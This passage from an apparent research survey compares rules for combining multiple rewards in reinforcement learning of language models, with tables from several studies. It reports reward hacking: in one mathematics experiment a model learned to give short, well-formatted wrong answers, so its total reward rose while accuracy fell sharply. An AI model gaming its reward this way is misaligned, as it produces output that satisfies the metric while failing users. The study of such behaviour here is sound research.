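| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers. Cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect, but at least 95% of answers still stayed within the limit. Making the reward conditional had a much larger effect. At full weight under GDPO, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

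The cancellation that Wang found in simulated household tasks explains part of this. When every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward differs, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A weight of 0.25 therefore pushes the model towards short wrong answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after standardising, so a lower weight weakens this push. The conditional reward removes it entirely, because a short wrong answer gets no reward.

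Liu and colleagues conclude that weights work more predictably once the length reward is conditional. On AIME, this holds for GRPO, where each cut in that reward's weight produced more over-long answers. Under GDPO, however, the first cut raised the share of over-long answers from 12.3% to 31.9%, and the next two together added less than one percentage point.

In most comparisons of combination rules, one rule may do better only because it implies a better weight. The sweep also helps to address this objection. GRPO with a length weight of 0.25 averaged 68.8% accuracy over the five benchmarks, with 2.1% of answers too long. GDPO at full weight matched that accuracy with 0.2% of answers too long. No weight in the sweep gave GRPO both that accuracy and so few overlong answers.

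Weights had more effect in another mathematics experiment, reported in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three benchmarks. Training with equal weights on accuracy, format and length lowered this to 37.5%, while giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward lowered it only to 45.9%. Raising a reward's weight can therefore shift behaviour in the intended direction without giving that reward the intended priority.

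### Rewards that agree and rewards that conflict

The strongest evidence that the rule hardly matters comes from Williams, who compared seven rules in 2024, including the weighted sum, minimum, median and product. Williams used GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements to train a preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness. The six rules tested as predictors of human preferences did about equally well. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium with each rule and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the resulting models. Every rule beat training on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise".

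Several of the principles correlated fairly strongly, so the rules rank fewer pairs of replies differently. GPT-2-medium is also a very weak model, so it may rarely write a reply that is excellent on one principle and terrible on another. People judged only models trained with the weighted sum, so they never compared the rules.

Yuan and colleagues tested the same two rules on tasks with different amounts of conflict. One rule kept equal weights throughout. The other kept raising the weight of rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. These are the results for the Qwen3 model:

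| Task and measure | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Answers with citations, correctness | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| Open-ended questions, average of three learned scores | 78.9 | 79.5 |

The learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, so the combination rule made little difference. In mathematics, the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three rewards. Between steps 35 and 40, its average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%.

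The equal-weight model, however, did better on the sum it was trained on. Its accuracy, format and length scores averaged 75.4, compared with 66.8 for the adaptive model, which scored about 24 points lower on format and 23 points higher on accuracy. Most people would prefer the adaptive model, but that preference depends on how much they think format is worth.

The training algorithm also matters. With equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value network. The adaptive rule's lead was 23 points under GRPO, but only 5 under GDPO and 3 under PPO. Fixed weights alone therefore don't explain the collapse, since they hurt accuracy far more under GRPO.

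### When one reward falls as the total rises

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for when this kind of conflict makes a reward fall. For a small update of size η,

change in average Rᵢ ≈ η · covariance(Rᵢ, combined score)

The covariance is over the replies that the policy writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum it equals

w₁ · covariance(Rᵢ, R₁) + … + wₙ · covariance(Rᵢ, Rₙ)

If the covariances between the rewards are all positive, any positive weights improve every reward, at least at first. If some are negative, the weights can determine which reward falls. In the household chemicals example, with A, B and C equally likely, the covariance with the plain sum is 0.51 for helpfulness and −0.33 for harmlessness, so the first update makes replies more helpful and less safe. Doubling the harmlessness scores changes the covariances to −0.49 and 0.67, so the first update makes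 replies less helpful and safer.

Lu and Jiang trained three small models on mathematics with ten rules each, rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Interference depended more on the starting model than on the rule. Eighteen of the 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum caused interference, and eight of the ten rules improved all three objectives.

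A Qwen2.5 model trained on accuracy alone finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it trained on all three rewards, so unstable training was not the only cause of the conflict. The covariance condition doesn't fully explain the decline either, because accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. The condition describes a single small step and can't predict the result of hundreds of steps.

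The best rule also differed between models when Liang and colleagues trained them on science questions with rewards for correctness and format. Their overall score averages the results for accuracy, format and both together.

| Model | Sum | Product | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The product did poorly on the middle model mostly because fewer answers had the right format. On the harder benchmark, the sum and the product both gave 27.9% accuracy, but 77% of answers had the right format with the sum and only 38% with the product. This is probably because a product of pass-or-fail rewards gives no credit for format when the answer is wrong.

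### Requirements that one reply can meet together

The combination rule can affect learning even when all the requirements can be met at once. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to write programs that label multiples of two chosen numbers. They tested every program with 60 checks, one for each input from 1 to 60, and some programs passed them all.

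They compared the product of the check scores with their mean. The product is 1 only for a perfect program. Their own method ranks one program above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. It leaves two programs unranked if each passes a check that the other fails. They counted a run as successful if the policy learned to write a perfect program at least 90% of the time.

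| Pair of numbers | Product | Mean | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The product gave no signal until the policy happened to write a perfect program. The mean gave a signal before then, but it could be high for programs that passed many easy checks and failed a necessary one. When the two numbers were 3 and 11, policies trained on the mean passed 98% of checks on average partway through training, but had a 0.03% chance of correctly handling the input 33, which is a multiple of both.

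The Pareto method also uses a different training objective from GRPO, so Yamashita and colleagues tested the other two rankings with that objective. The all-or-nothing ranking still never succeeded. Ranking by the mean was slower than the Pareto ranking for the first two pairs and failed in two of five runs for the third. The difference therefore comes at least partly from how the checks are combined.

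### Changes that accuracy doesn't measure

An experiment can also miss a large effect by measuring the wrong behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a small language model to recommend products, using scores from an existing recommendation model as the only reward. They split each score into the product's average over all users and the current user's deviation from that average. One correction subtracts the average, and another also divides by the standard deviation of that product's scores.

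An evaluation on sports products, with one way of encoding them as text, measured how many different products the model ranked first for at least one user and how often a user's actual next product appeared in the model's top ten.

| Reward | Different products ranked first | Next product in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 840 | 4.7% |
| Raw score | 169 | 4.2% |
| Average subtracted | 699 | 4.3% |
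| Average subtracted and rescaled | 1,652 | 4.6% |

Across two datasets and two encodings, subtracting the average from the raw score produced 1.5 to 4.1 times as many different top recommendations as the raw score alone. Rescaling as well produced 1.6 to 9.8 times as many. The choice of reward hardly changed accuracy.

These corrections change which products the reward favours, because each product gets its own zero and unit. Standardising all of one user's scores together would not have this effect, since GRPO already cancels any shift or positive scaling applied to every reply in a group. When Li and colleagues tried this with a limit on extreme scores, the number of top products on the sports data was 205, close to the 169 for the raw score. The study used only one reward, so it shows how strongly the choice of zero and unit can affect behaviour, but not how to balance two rewards.

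### An experiment that would settle more

The largest effects in these comparisons come from rewards for format, length and correct answers, where most people agree on what a good reply is. Trading off helpfulness against harmlessness is harder, because people disagree about the right balance. Yuan and colleagues say their method still needs testing on strongly conflicting rewards and on safety, among other areas. The log-sigmoid and MaxMin-RLHF experiments involved conflicting preferences, but models judged the results. No comparison in this section trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters or had people judge one rule against another.

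A better test would start with separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, trained on human comparisons and then frozen. Researchers would train several large models, each several times with each rule: the plain sum, standardised sum, log-sigmoid rule, product and minimum. They would then double the harmlessness scores and repeat the training to see which rules are sensitive to units in practice. They would also sort the prompts by how often the two reward models disagree, since the rules should differ most where disagreement is common.

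The most important step would be to try many weights, thresholds or reference replies for each rule, at the same distance from the starting model. If weighted sums could reproduce the behaviour of every other rule, the dispute would only be about which weights to choose. The form of the rule would also matter if other rules produced compromises like reply B that no weighted sum produced, and people preferred those compromises in a blind comparison.
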